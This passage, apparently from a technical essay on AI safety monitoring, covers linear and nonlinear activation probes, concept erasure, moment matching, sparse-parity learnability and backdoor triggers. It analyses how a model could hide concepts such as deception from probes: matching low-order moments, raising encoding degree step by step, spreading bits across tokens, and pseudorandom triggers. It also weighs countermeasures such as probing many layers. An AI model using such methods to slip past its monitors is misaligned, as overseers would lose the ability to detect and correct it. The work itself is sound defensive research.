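### The probes that laboratories use

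Anthropic and Google both published details of their production probes in January 2026, and neither uses polynomial probes of degree 2 or higher. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which uses linear probes to screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token, a probe scores the model's activations, which may come from several layers joined into one long vector. The system averages these scores over a sliding window of recent tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a flag by itself.

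The probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. The combination works better than either part, apparently because the two pick up different signals. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in shadow mode, without letting it affect users, it flagged 0.05%. It used about a fortieth as much computation as a single language-model classifier that reads every exchange, and an eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes.

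Kramár and colleagues at Google compare several ways to turn activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash into one score. The simplest averages a linear score over all tokens. Others pass each token's activation through a small neural network and take a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. These averages work poorly on long inputs, where a harmful request may occupy only a small part of the text. One newer design therefore picks out the highest-scoring token, and another picks out the highest-scoring window of ten tokens.

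These choices add complexity that degree does not measure. The small networks are made of linear pieces joined at corners, which no polynomial of fixed degree matches exactly. Taking a maximum over tokens and applying a cutoff is equivalent to joining many tests with OR, and a single polynomial may need a high degree to match that. Both companies also use their extra computation to run a language model on uncertain cases instead of computing higher powers of the activations. In Google's tests, a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

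None of these researchers tested a monitor on a model trained to evade it. Oldfield and colleagues, Lee and Kondor, and Agarwal all fitted probes to finished models. Anthropic and Google tested against adversaries who rewrote their prompts. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours without finding one method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions, while Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor. But training can change how a model encodes harmfulness, while an attacker who can only write prompts has to work with the existing encoding.

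## Concept erasure: activations that linear and quadratic probes cannot read

Researchers can already deliberately hide a concept from trained low-degree probes. Concept erasure changes a model's activations as little as possible while ensuring that a given class of probes cannot be trained to detect the concept. Researchers use it for fairness, such as stopping a classifier of biographies from using gender, and for interpretability, to check whether a model relies on a concept. For monitoring, this work shows exactly which property of the activations defeats a trained probe of degree *d*, and that property is weaker than being unreadable at degree *d*.

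### Equal means

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear probe achieves a lower loss (the penalty that training minimises) than a constant guess exactly when the classes have the same average activation. The result covers every convex loss, including the logistic and squared losses normally used to train probes.

LEACE, the method named in the title, is the smallest edit that makes the class averages equal. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction along which the class averages differ, then undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes one direction out of hundreds or thousands. In a test on biographies processed by BERT, an early Google language model, LEACE reduced a linear probe for gender to chance accuracy. It lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession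 only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. If the model had kept a nonlinear copy that later layers could use equally well, the loss should have risen much less. But nobody had trained these models with the erasure in place, and Belrose and colleagues left open whether gradient-based training would get around it by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

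Even for linear probes, the guarantee holds only on the data used to fit the eraser, and a small difference between the averages usually remains on new data. The guarantee also covers all inputs taken together, not each group within them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied chest X-rays in which 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE erased the chest-tube label from the activations, probes could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers also proved that if two labels are associated and the activations keep a linear signal for the first, erasing the second across all inputs must leave the second linearly readable within at least one group defined by the first.

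Their simplest example is an XOR. Suppose an activation stores only whether "the answer is deceptive" and "the prompt is in English" have different truth values, and that the two statements are independent and each true half the time. The activation alone then contains no information about deception, so a monitor of any degree fails. But a monitor that also receives the prompt's language as side information can determine perfectly whether the answer is deceptive.

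### Matching moments up to degree *d*

The result about averages extends to polynomials. A moment of degree *j* is the average of a product of *j* activation entries, with repeats allowed, so the degree-1 moments are the averages of the entries. If the classes have the same moments of degrees 1 and 2, they also have the same covariances, which describe how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

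Suppose that flagged and benign inputs are equally common and that their moments agree up to degree *d*. Then the best probe of degree *d* under logistic loss is a constant:

1. Let *p* be any polynomial of degree at most *d*. It is a constant plus a weighted sum of products of at most *d* entries. Each product has the same average in both classes, so *p* does too. Call this average *m*.
2. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵖ) on a flagged input and log(1 + eᵖ) on a benign one. Both functions are convex, so the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score. (This is Jensen's inequality.) The overall loss is therefore at least ½ log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ½ log(1 + eᵐ).
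3. This bound is lowest at *m* = 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. A probe that outputs 0 on every input has exactly this loss.
4. Both functions are strictly convex, so a probe whose score varies from input to input has a higher loss.

For squared loss with labels 1 and 0, the same steps give a bound of ½(*m* − 1)² + ½*m*². Its lowest value is ¼, at *m* = ½, so the best probe outputs ½ on every input.

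The converse also holds. Suppose some product *q* of at most *d* entries has a higher average on flagged inputs than on benign ones. Adding a small multiple ε*q* to the constant probe 0 changes the logistic loss at a rate of one quarter of the difference between the benign and flagged averages (benign minus flagged). This rate is negative, so the new probe has a lower loss. Quirke and Belrose (2025) proved both directions in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, for any number of classes, whether or not they are equally common. Parity is the extreme case, because the odd and even inputs on *n* random bits have the same moments up to degree *n* − 1.

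Hiding a concept from every trained cubic probe on Mistral-7B generally requires satisfying about 11.5 billion equations, one for each coefficient of a full cubic polynomial except the constant. But only three are needed if the concept affects a single direction and everything else in the activation is independent of both that direction and the concept, because then only the moments along that direction matter.

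### Quadratic erasure

An eraser that defeats quadratic probes has to give every class the same covariance as well as the same mean. *Representation Surgery* (2024) matched both to steer a model, moving one class's activations to resemble another's. Quirke and Belrose derived the smallest edit that gives all classes the same mean and covariance. Their method, QLEACE, applies a different affine map to each class, so it needs the label of every input. A single affine map for all classes would have to discard directions until the remaining covariances agreed, which could also remove much of the other information.

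They tested the method by editing small photographs and then training networks to classify them. The table shows how hard the classes were to learn from CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes. Difficulty is measured as the area under the curve of test loss against the amount of training data, so a lower number means easier learning.

| Network | Unedited | Linear erasure (LEACE) | Quadratic erasure (QLEACE) |
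|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

After quadratic erasure, the classes were much harder for the simple network to learn than in the unedited pictures, but far easier for ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier. In related runs, the loss of the modern networks stayed high for about 16 passes through the data and then dropped sharply, ending below the loss on unedited pictures. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. They explain that pixel values lie in a box, which QLEACE turns into a different slanted shape for each class. The higher moments carry information about that shape, which a sufficiently powerful network can learn to use.

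Information that trained quadratic probes cannot detect can therefore be easier for a deep network to extract than the original signal. This matters for monitoring because a model that already represents a concept has access to the label, as QLEACE does, so in principle it can encode flagged and benign inputs differently while matching their low-order moments.

### Erasure beyond polynomials

The proof about moments works for any fixed list of features, not just products. If each feature has the same average in both classes, a trained weighted sum of them is a constant. Kernels allow very long lists. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors, and it corresponds to a list of features that can be infinite. A polynomial kernel of degree *d* corresponds to products of up to *d* entries.

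*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) used kernels to erase gender from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent single words. An eraser removed one direction in feature space while a classifier tried to recover gender. A small neural network then converted the result back into ordinary vectors. Before erasure, every kernel probe predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy.

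| Probe | Accuracy when the eraser used the same kernel and settings | Accuracy when it used another kernel or other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 55–65% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 93–96% |
| Laplace | 75% | 89–94% |
| Small neural network | not applicable | 97% |

The protection barely carried over to other nonlinear probes. Even polynomial probes recovered gender when the erasure had used a polynomial kernel with different settings. Polynomial kernels of the same degree normally use the same products of a vector's entries with different scaling, so an exact erasure would have worked against all of them. The failure must come from probes of higher degree, approximation, or both. Approximation is hard to avoid because the edited features may not match any actual vector. For example, an edit could leave the first entry at 0.5 but set the feature for its square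 to 0, and no vector has both values.

Later methods have tried to defeat all probes at once, which Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) still described as largely an open problem in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier erasers on BERT with several nonlinear probes. Even after the best eraser, the probes could still predict gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. They argue that earlier kernel methods fail because a probe can apply new nonlinear functions to the edited activations. Their own method, Obliviator, repeatedly edits the activations and measures how much they still depend on the concept, using a kernel for which a measured dependence of zero means full statistical independence. It brought the probes close to chance, but it also removed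 other information from the activations.

The loss can be much smaller. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce the edited activation and a decoder to rebuild the original from that plus the concept's label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can drop the concept and keep everything else. On BERT's activations for biographies, with gender probes near chance at about 56%, a classifier still predicted the profession correctly 74% of the time. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was about 56%, or 61% when the method could use the profession labels during erasure.

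Simai and colleagues prove that their method erases the concept completely if the reconstruction is perfect and the edited activation is fully independent of the concept. They also assume that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is not true of gender and profession. In practice, the evidence that the concept is gone comes from statistical tests and the probes they tried. *MANCE* (2026) improves on several erasers by keeping the edited activations within the region that natural activations occupy.

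If an activation is fully independent of the concept, monitors of every degree fail, but the model's later layers can't recover the concept from it either. A model that still acts on a re-encoded concept must therefore leave some difference between the classes' activations. At most, it can keep that difference out of the low-order moments.

### A trained probe and the best rule of its degree

An example with a single number *z* shows how much a trained probe can miss. Suppose *z* is +1 or −1 with equal probability on benign inputs. On flagged inputs, it is 0 with probability 1/2, and √2 or −√2 with probability 1/4 each.

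| Average of | Benign | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *z* | 0 | 0 |
| *z*² | 1 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 |
| *z*³ | 0 | 0 |
| *z*⁴ | 1 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 |

Benign and flagged inputs have the same moments of *z* up to degree 3, so a trained cubic probe learns nothing. The degree-4 polynomial (*z*² − 1)² separates them perfectly, since it is 0 on every benign input and 1 on every flagged one.

Yet the rule "flag if *z*² exceeds 1.5" has degree 2 and is right 75% of the time. It catches the flagged inputs at ±√2, misses those at 0, and raises no false alarms. A cubic can do better. For example, −(*z* + 1.2)(*z* + 0.5)(*z* − 0.5) is positive at −√2 and 0 and negative at the other three values, so it misses only the flagged inputs at +√2.

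| Degree | Accuracy of the trained probe | Accuracy of the best rule | Flagged inputs the best rule can catch without false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 87.5% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These accuracies match those for Lee and Kondor's circle with eight alternating points because the values of *z* are the horizontal coordinates of those points when they are spaced evenly on a circle of radius √2, starting on the horizontal axis. Circles with more points give similar examples for any number of matched moments.

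Training doesn't find the quadratic rule because the loss depends on how wrong each score is, while accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff the score falls. The score *z*² − 1.5 is −1.5 at *z* = 0, so the loss heavily penalises the flagged inputs there. The rule's average logistic loss is 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the constant probe. The proof shows that rescaling the score or changing its constant can't bring the loss below 0.69.

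AUROC can miss the rule too. The score *z*² is higher than every benign score on half the flagged inputs and lower on the other half, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The cubic above has an AUROC of 0.75, even though the trained cubic is constant and has an AUROC of 0.5. He and colleagues likewise point out that, under linear erasure, equal class averages give a fully trained linear probe an AUROC of 0.5 on its own training data, but other linear scores may still rank the classes better than chance.

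If newly trained probes of degrees 1, 2 and 3 all perform at chance, the classes probably agree in their low moments. Because of this gap, however, a useful monitor of one of those degrees may still exist. Refitting with a standard loss therefore gives only an upper limit on the readout degree. In this example, an evaluator who needed just 75% accuracy would put the readout degree at 4, when it is actually 2.

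Finding the better rule is harder than fitting a probe. The number of errors changes in jumps as the coefficients change, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. In one dimension, a builder can try every cutoff, but an activation has thousands of dimensions. A builder could instead ignore the flagged examples and look for values that benign inputs never produce. That would find the rule *z*² > 1.5, because no benign value is that large. It would work less well on an encoding whose flagged values all fell within the benign range.

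The gap also limits how far training against a probe would change a model. Once the moments match up to the probe's degree, the best probe is a constant, so a penalty based on its score is the same for flagged and benign inputs. That penalty would not push the model to remove the unusual values at ±√2. A developer could therefore keep a different kind of monitor out of training and use it only to check for those values.

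Matching moments also makes the concept less robust to noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to *z* makes even the best decoder get about 11% of inputs wrong, mostly because 1 and √2 are so close. With a linear encoding of +1 for flagged and −1 for benign, the same noise would cause fewer than one error in a million.

### How many moments have to match

Matching only the averages of the two classes gives little protection against the best linear rule. Suppose benign inputs store 100 independent random bits, while flagged inputs store either all ones or all zeros, with equal probability. Each bit is a fair coin flip in both classes, so a trained linear probe gives the same output on every input. But the rule "flag if more than 75 bits are ones" catches half the flagged inputs and raises a false alarm on fewer than one benign input in a million.

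Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues (2009), in *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces*, found how many moments have to match before every linear rule must do badly. A set of bits is *k*-wise independent if any *k* of them behave like independent fair coin flips, even though the whole set may follow a pattern. For bits coded as +1 and −1, this is the same as matching the moments of fully random bits up to degree *k*. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that every linear rule then flags the two kinds of input at rates within ε of each other, provided that *k* is at least

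C · (1/ε²) · log²(1/ε),

where *C* is a fixed constant. The total number of bits does not matter, and neither do the rule's weights or cutoff.

The proof puts the rule between two polynomials. Let *h* be 1 when the rule flags an input and 0 otherwise. Suppose some polynomial *q* of degree *k* is never below *h*, and its average on fully random bits is at most ε higher than that of *h*. Since *q* has the same average on *k*-wise independent bits as on fully random bits, the rule flags *k*-wise independent bits at most ε more often than fully random ones. A second polynomial that is never above *h* limits the difference in the other direction.

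Most of the proof consists of building the two polynomials. When no single weight dominates, the weighted sum of random bits closely follows a bell curve, so a polynomial in that sum alone is enough. When a few weights dominate, the proof handles the bits with those weights separately. It can do this because any small group of bits is fully random.

Earlier work by Itai Benjamini, Ori Gurel-Gurevich and Ron Peled shows that this guarantee is close to the best possible. If *k* is much smaller than 1/(ε² log(1/ε)), some *k*-wise independent bits have a majority of ones noticeably more often than random bits do. Parity follows the same pattern. On 100 bits, the moments match up to degree 99 and the best linear rule is 54% accurate, so its flag rates on the two classes differ by 8 percentage points, close to 1/√99, or about 10 points. To guarantee a difference below one point, *k* would have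 to be on the order of 10,000, ignoring the constant and the logarithms, which is more than the number of entries in a Mistral-7B activation.

Combining linear probes with AND or OR overcomes the limits on threshold degree but not this limit. *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010) extended the guarantee to combinations of linear rules. For an AND of *m* linear rules, the guarantee holds when moments match up to a degree of about m⁶/ε², again ignoring logarithms and provided that no bit is too heavily biased toward one value.

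Blocking monitors of higher degree requires matching more moments. For the parity of *n* bits, the even and odd classes have the same moments up to degree *n* − 1, yet the degree a monitor needs for a given accuracy grows only with √*n*. Any general guarantee against degree-*d* rules therefore requires matching moments up to a degree that grows at least in proportion to *d*².

These guarantees cover the worst case. An encoding that spreads the concept thinly across many entries can defeat every linear rule with far fewer matched moments. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, each following an independent bell curve with mean 0 and a variance of 1 on benign inputs and 1.1 on flagged ones. Only the averages and other odd moments match. Yet the two bell curves are almost the same in any direction, so no linear rule can flag the two classes at rates more than 1.2 percentage points apart. A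 quadratic monitor can detect the concept by comparing the sum of the squared entries with a suitable cutoff, which gives the right answer more than 98% of the time.

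## Sparse parity: can gradient descent find a high-degree encoding?

Concept erasure calculates its encodings directly. A model under pressure from a monitor would have to find such an encoding by gradient descent, in small steps that each lower the loss slightly. Sparse parity is the standard test of how hard that can be. The input is *n* random bits, the label is the parity of *k* of them, and the learner has to work out which *k*. Since parity on *k* bits has threshold degree *k*, a larger *k* makes the search harder and also requires a more complex monitor.

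### A search with almost no signal

There are 2,016 ways to choose two bits from 64, and about 75 million ways to choose six. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains why a nearly correct choice doesn't help. The parities of two different sets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner with five of the six bits right scores 50%, the same as one with all six wrong.

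Gradient descent adjusts weights instead of guessing sets, but it runs into the same problem. With squared loss, the label affects the gradient for a given weight only through the average of y·g(x), where *y* is the label (+1 or −1) and g(x) is the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. Different parities are uncorrelated, so if *g* has a mean square of 1, its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. Dividing that total among 75 million possible sets gives a typical correlation of about 1/8,700. The average over a batch of *B* examples has a random error of about 1/√*B*, so the batch would need about 75 million examples for the signal to match the noise. For a parity of two bits, it would need about 2,000.

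The statistical-query model makes this into a general limit. A learner in this model can query only averages over the data, each with some error. Gradient descent on noisy averages fits that description. Barak and colleagues note that such a learner needs on the order of *n*ᵏ queries to find a sparse parity.

Forty noise-free examples would almost always be enough to identify the right set of six. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds it from slightly more than 64 examples, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. This method fails when the labels are noisy. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that every known algorithm for noisy labels takes time *n* to a power that grows in proportion to *k*.

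Networks do learn small cases. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on up to 30 bits with *k* up to 4, and the number of steps grew roughly as the theory predicts. The error typically stayed near 50% for most of the run and then fell suddenly. None of a million runs finished much earlier than usual, so the networks were not succeeding by luck. They learn because the gradients differ slightly between bits. The gradient for a bit in the hidden set depends on the parity of the other *k* − 1 hidden bits, while the gradient for any other bit depends on a parity of *k* + 1 bits. The units of a network usually correlate more with shorter parities, so the weights on the hidden bits grow larger than the others long before the error falls.

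*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares what a network needs to store a sparse parity of *k* out of *n* bits with what it needs to find one. Once the set of bits is known, a number of units proportional to *k* is enough. To find the set, the number of fresh examples multiplied by the network's effective width (a measure of how varied its units are) must be on the order of *n*ᵏ⁻¹, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on *k*. With 64 bits, this product is 64 for a set of two and about 1.1 billion for a set of six, which a wide network could reach in a long training run. With 4,096 bits, the number of entries in a Mistral-7B activation, a set of six would require about 10¹⁸.

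Transformers, the type of network behind language models, seem especially bad at learning long parities. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) trained small transformers and ordinary feedforward networks on the parity of half the input bits. Both reliably learned the parity of 8 of 16 bits from 8,000 examples. The feedforward network learned 11 of 22 from 80,000 examples, but the transformer reached only 70% accuracy on that task, even with 240,000 examples and a much longer run. When every example was new and training stopped after 10,000 steps, the transformer failed on any parity longer than 5 of 10 bits.

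### Staircases

A pure parity is the worst case because nothing simpler correlates with it. If the target also contains shorter products, gradient descent can learn it in stages. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₁x₂. The target correlates with x₁, so the network learns that term quickly. A unit that already depends on x₁ then receives a clear gradient toward x₂, which it would not have received if the target were only x₁x₂.

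Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, use a number called the leap to measure how hard a target is for SGD to learn. They write the target as a sum of products of bits and add the products one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product brings in, using the order that makes this number smallest. They conjecture that training time on *n* bits grows as *n* to the power of the leap, or *n*² if the leap is 1, and prove a version of this for two-layer networks under extra assumptions.

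| Target on 64 bits | Leap | Conjectured time, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 4,096 |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 4,096 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 262,144 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 69 billion |

The first and last targets both contain a product of six bits, but the first takes far less time to learn because it also contains terms of every lower degree.

With more layers, the steps can be larger. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, studied targets in which each level combines a few products from the level below. One example on 64 bits is the sum of the products of neighbouring pairs, of fours, and so on up to the product of all 64. They proved that a deep network trained one layer at a time learns such targets efficiently, with the degree doubling at each level. Dandi,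 Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, proposed a similar account of deep learning in general. In their simplified model, each layer selects features that have a low-degree correlation with the label, given what the previous layer computed. A pattern that has high degree in the input can then have low degree a few layers later.

So gradient descent can reach a high degree when every intermediate stage lowers the loss. It is less clear whether a re-encoding would have such stages.

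### The preference for simple rules

Even when networks can learn a complex rule, they tend to learn simpler ones first. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages first, then covariances, and higher-order statistics only later. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found a similar order in networks that generate images by removing noise. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), language models learn interactions among small numbers of tokens early in training.

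Trained probes of higher degree can also use these statistics in this order. If a model stored both a linear and a high-degree copy of a concept, its later layers would probably learn to use the linear one first. *Position* also mentions another possible explanation, that networks favour whatever patterns are most common in their data, and natural data is rich in low-order patterns. If so, the preference for low-order patterns might not survive training that consistently rewards a high-order one.

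Transformers also favour rules of low sensitivity. The sensitivity of a rule on an input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For the parity of *k* bits it is always *k*. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that sensitivity is polynomially related to the degree of the polynomial that equals the rule. The threshold degree is never higher than that degree, so low sensitivity limits both. But a low threshold degree does not imply low sensitivity, because a majority vote has threshold degree 1 and is very sensitive when the vote is close.

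In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely does not compute parity, or even sparse parity, once inputs are long enough. In their experiments, the bias toward low-sensitivity functions persisted after training. But by the same theorem, a random transformer also almost surely fails to compute the rule "the first bit is 1", which has degree 1. The theorem applies to very long inputs, so it provides little evidence about encodings in an activation of fixed length.

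An older result may be more relevant. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) showed that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive rule must be at a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights sharply increase the loss. A high-degree encoding might therefore be hard to keep through further training, as well as to find.

Noise strengthens the preference for simple rules, though parity is an exception. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on inputs with randomly flipped bits. When the target was a random rule that depends on a few bits, the transformers usually learned a simpler, incorrect rule that did almost as well on the noisy data. Some still learned the parity of 4 bits among 20. Parity has no such simpler rule, since parity itself is the best predictor even from noisy bits.

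### Training the encoder and decoder together

Sparse parity may overstate the difficulty of re-encoding. In the parity problem, the hidden set is fixed in advance. When a model re-encodes a concept, training changes both the layers that write it (the encoder) and the layers that read it (the decoder), so any of the 75 million sets would work as long as both use the same one. The model also starts with the concept already stored in readable form.

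Gradient descent still has to train the encoder and decoder to work together. Suppose the decoder multiplies several signals, each of which starts with a strength of 0.1. The product of two has strength 0.01, and the product of six has strength 0.000001. Until the signals grow, the longer product contributes almost nothing to the output, so the gradient for strengthening any of them is very small. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a related problem in tree-shaped networks that learn the parity of *n* bits. No bad local minimum stops training, but from some starting points every descending path has order at least *n*/2, which makes it extremely flat at first.

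A model could avoid learning the long product all at once by raising the degree one step at a time. While some linear trace of the concept remains, the decoder has a strong signal to learn from, and adding one more factor to the product is a leap of only 1. If the monitor's penalty then weakens the linear trace, the product can replace it, and the next step starts from there. Later layers can also help earlier ones learn. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) constructs a task in which information flowing back from later layers lets the first layer learn features that layer-by-layer training misses. Barak and colleagues had earlier found a parity network that learned only when all its layers trained together.

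The hardness of sparse parity therefore does little to stop training from reaching a high-degree encoding gradually. A better reason to expect a low degree is that the penalty stops raising the degree once the classes' moments match up to the probe's degree. Training against a linear probe, for example, creates pressure to reach degree 2 but not degree 3. Noise and the preference for simple rules favor lower degrees throughout.

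A toy experiment provides some evidence for the first step. In it, a small residual network kept using a feature that a retrained linear probe at one layer could barely read.

### The model has to decode the concept too

However a model stores a concept, it has a limited number of layers in which to decode the concept and act on it. Suppose that every layer is quadratic, meaning that each entry of its output is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in the entries of its input. Composing polynomials multiplies their degrees, so two layers give degree at most 4 and *j* layers at most 2ʲ. If a linear probe can read the concept *j* layers later, substituting those layers' polynomials into the probe gives a polynomial of degree at most 2ʲ that reads the concept equally well at the current layer. A concept with readout degree 64 would therefore need at least six more layers before a linear probe could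 read it.

This is a good argument for monitoring several layers. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, and a linear probe on each takes about 131,000 coefficients in total, far fewer than a full quadratic on one layer. If every layer has a probe, the concept must be unreadable at all of them to escape detection. If only every fourth layer has one, the model could decode the concept between monitored layers and encode it again, but the concept's readout degree at the earlier monitored layer would then be at most 2³, or 8. Adding probes also increases false alarms, since 32 probes that each wrongly flag 0.1% of inputs could together flag up to 3.2%.

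Real layers are not quadratic. A single layer of units with cutoffs can make the parity of any number of bits readable by a linear probe, as in Minsky and Papert's construction. For networks with smooth units and moderate weights, Ren and colleagues proved that a polynomial whose degree grows fairly slowly with input length comes close to the network's output on random bits. But for a one-layer network on 4,096 bits, their bound on the degree is about 100 billion even with every constant set to 1, which is too high to give a useful limit for a monitor.

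Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, can raise the degree further. It multiplies the activations of two tokens to get a score, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average a third set of values. Even without softmax this has degree 3, so attention followed by a quadratic step would raise the limit from 2ʲ to 6ʲ. Softmax is a ratio of exponentials, which no polynomial matches exactly. The resulting rule also depends on many token positions. If a model spreads the bits of a concept over several tokens, a probe that reads one position at a time may fail to detect the concept at any degree.

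Normalization is less of a problem for low-degree monitors. It subtracts the average of an activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ, which is the square root of a quadratic. Suppose a linear probe flags an input after normalization when s/σ exceeds a positive cutoff *c*, where *s* is a weighted sum of the entries before the division. This happens exactly when *s* is positive and s² exceeds c²σ². A monitor can therefore give the same answer before normalization by requiring an input to pass both a linear test and a quadratic test, although a single polynomial might need a much higher degree.

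The largest gap is that the concept may never become linearly readable between layers. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gives the wrong answer when it is being deceptive. Its answer is then the XOR of "the true answer is yes" and "this answer is deceptive". One layer could compute the answer directly from an encoded form of both, and deception would never have a direction of its own in any layer's output. If linear probes can read both the true answer and the answer the model is about to give, a quadratic rule on their two scores could still detect the deception.

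### The monitor's own learning problem

A low readout degree is useful only if the monitor's builder can find the right polynomial. A general polynomial of degree 6 on 64 bits has about 83 million coefficients, and a monitor trained by gradient descent has the same nearly flat loss as any other network.

Builders can instead have a computer check every possible set of six bits. Suppose they have 1,000 examples and 10% of the labels are wrong. The correct set agrees with about 900 labels, while the best of the 75 million wrong sets agrees with only about 590. If the labels are nearly free of noise, Gaussian elimination is much faster. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, notes that theories based on low-degree polynomials wrongly predict some related problems to be hard, because those theories don't cover elimination, which has a high degree.

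This works only if the builder knows where the bits are. If they could be any six of 4,096 entries, the builder has about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ sets to check, and if they could lie along arbitrary directions, the number of possible sets is infinite.

A builder can avoid part of this difficulty by copying the working decoder in the model's later layers into the monitor. Checkpoints from training may also help. If the encoding's degree rose one step at a time, the builder can follow the same steps by refitting the monitor at each checkpoint.

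*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved a related result about backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave on certain inputs (triggers). If the rule enters training only through labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training procedure. So no efficient training procedure of this kind can install a rule that is too hard to learn.

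Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. For a learnable rule, installation and recovery succeeded together as the number of examples grew. For a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. Kaneko concludes that relying on a linear probe is a poor choice by the defender rather than a fundamental limit. But recovering the rule may take as much computation as training the model did, and recovery isn't guaranteed for a defender with 1,000 labelled triggers if the training used a million.

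### Can cryptography hide a trigger from every probe?

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that some triggers are beyond the reach of every efficient probe, whatever its degree. The argument uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and an input and returns a string of bits. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key its outputs look random. Suppose a model contains such a function and misbehaves whenever the first output bit is 1, which happens on about half of all inputs. The proof that nobody can predict the trigger without the key is short:

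1. Suppose an efficient method could observe the model's behaviour on many inputs and then predict the trigger on new inputs noticeably better than chance.
2. Replace the pseudorandom function with a truly random one. On new inputs the trigger is now a fresh coin flip, so the method is right only half the time.
3. The method's accuracy therefore reveals which of the two functions is in use. But no efficient method can tell them apart, by the definition of a pseudorandom function.

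This is sound if pseudorandom functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Haralambiev then extends the result to probes. The model computes its activations efficiently from the input, so the model and probe together also compute a prediction efficiently from the input. By the theorem, that prediction should be no better than chance.

The extension fails because the model uses the key to compute its activations. The theorem is about methods that do not have the key, but the model's weights contain it, and a probe reads activations computed with it. The proof does not extend either, because in step 2 we can imitate the model's behaviour by querying the random function, but we cannot imitate activations computed with a key when there is no key.

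As a counterexample, suppose the model computes the pseudorandom function, writes the first output bit along one direction in its activations, and misbehaves if that bit is 1. Nobody without the key can predict the trigger from the input, but a linear probe along that direction always detects it, and a few labelled examples are enough to find the direction. Requiring that the activations be computable without the key would make the extension hold, but the activations could then contain no usable information about the trigger, so the model could not act on it.

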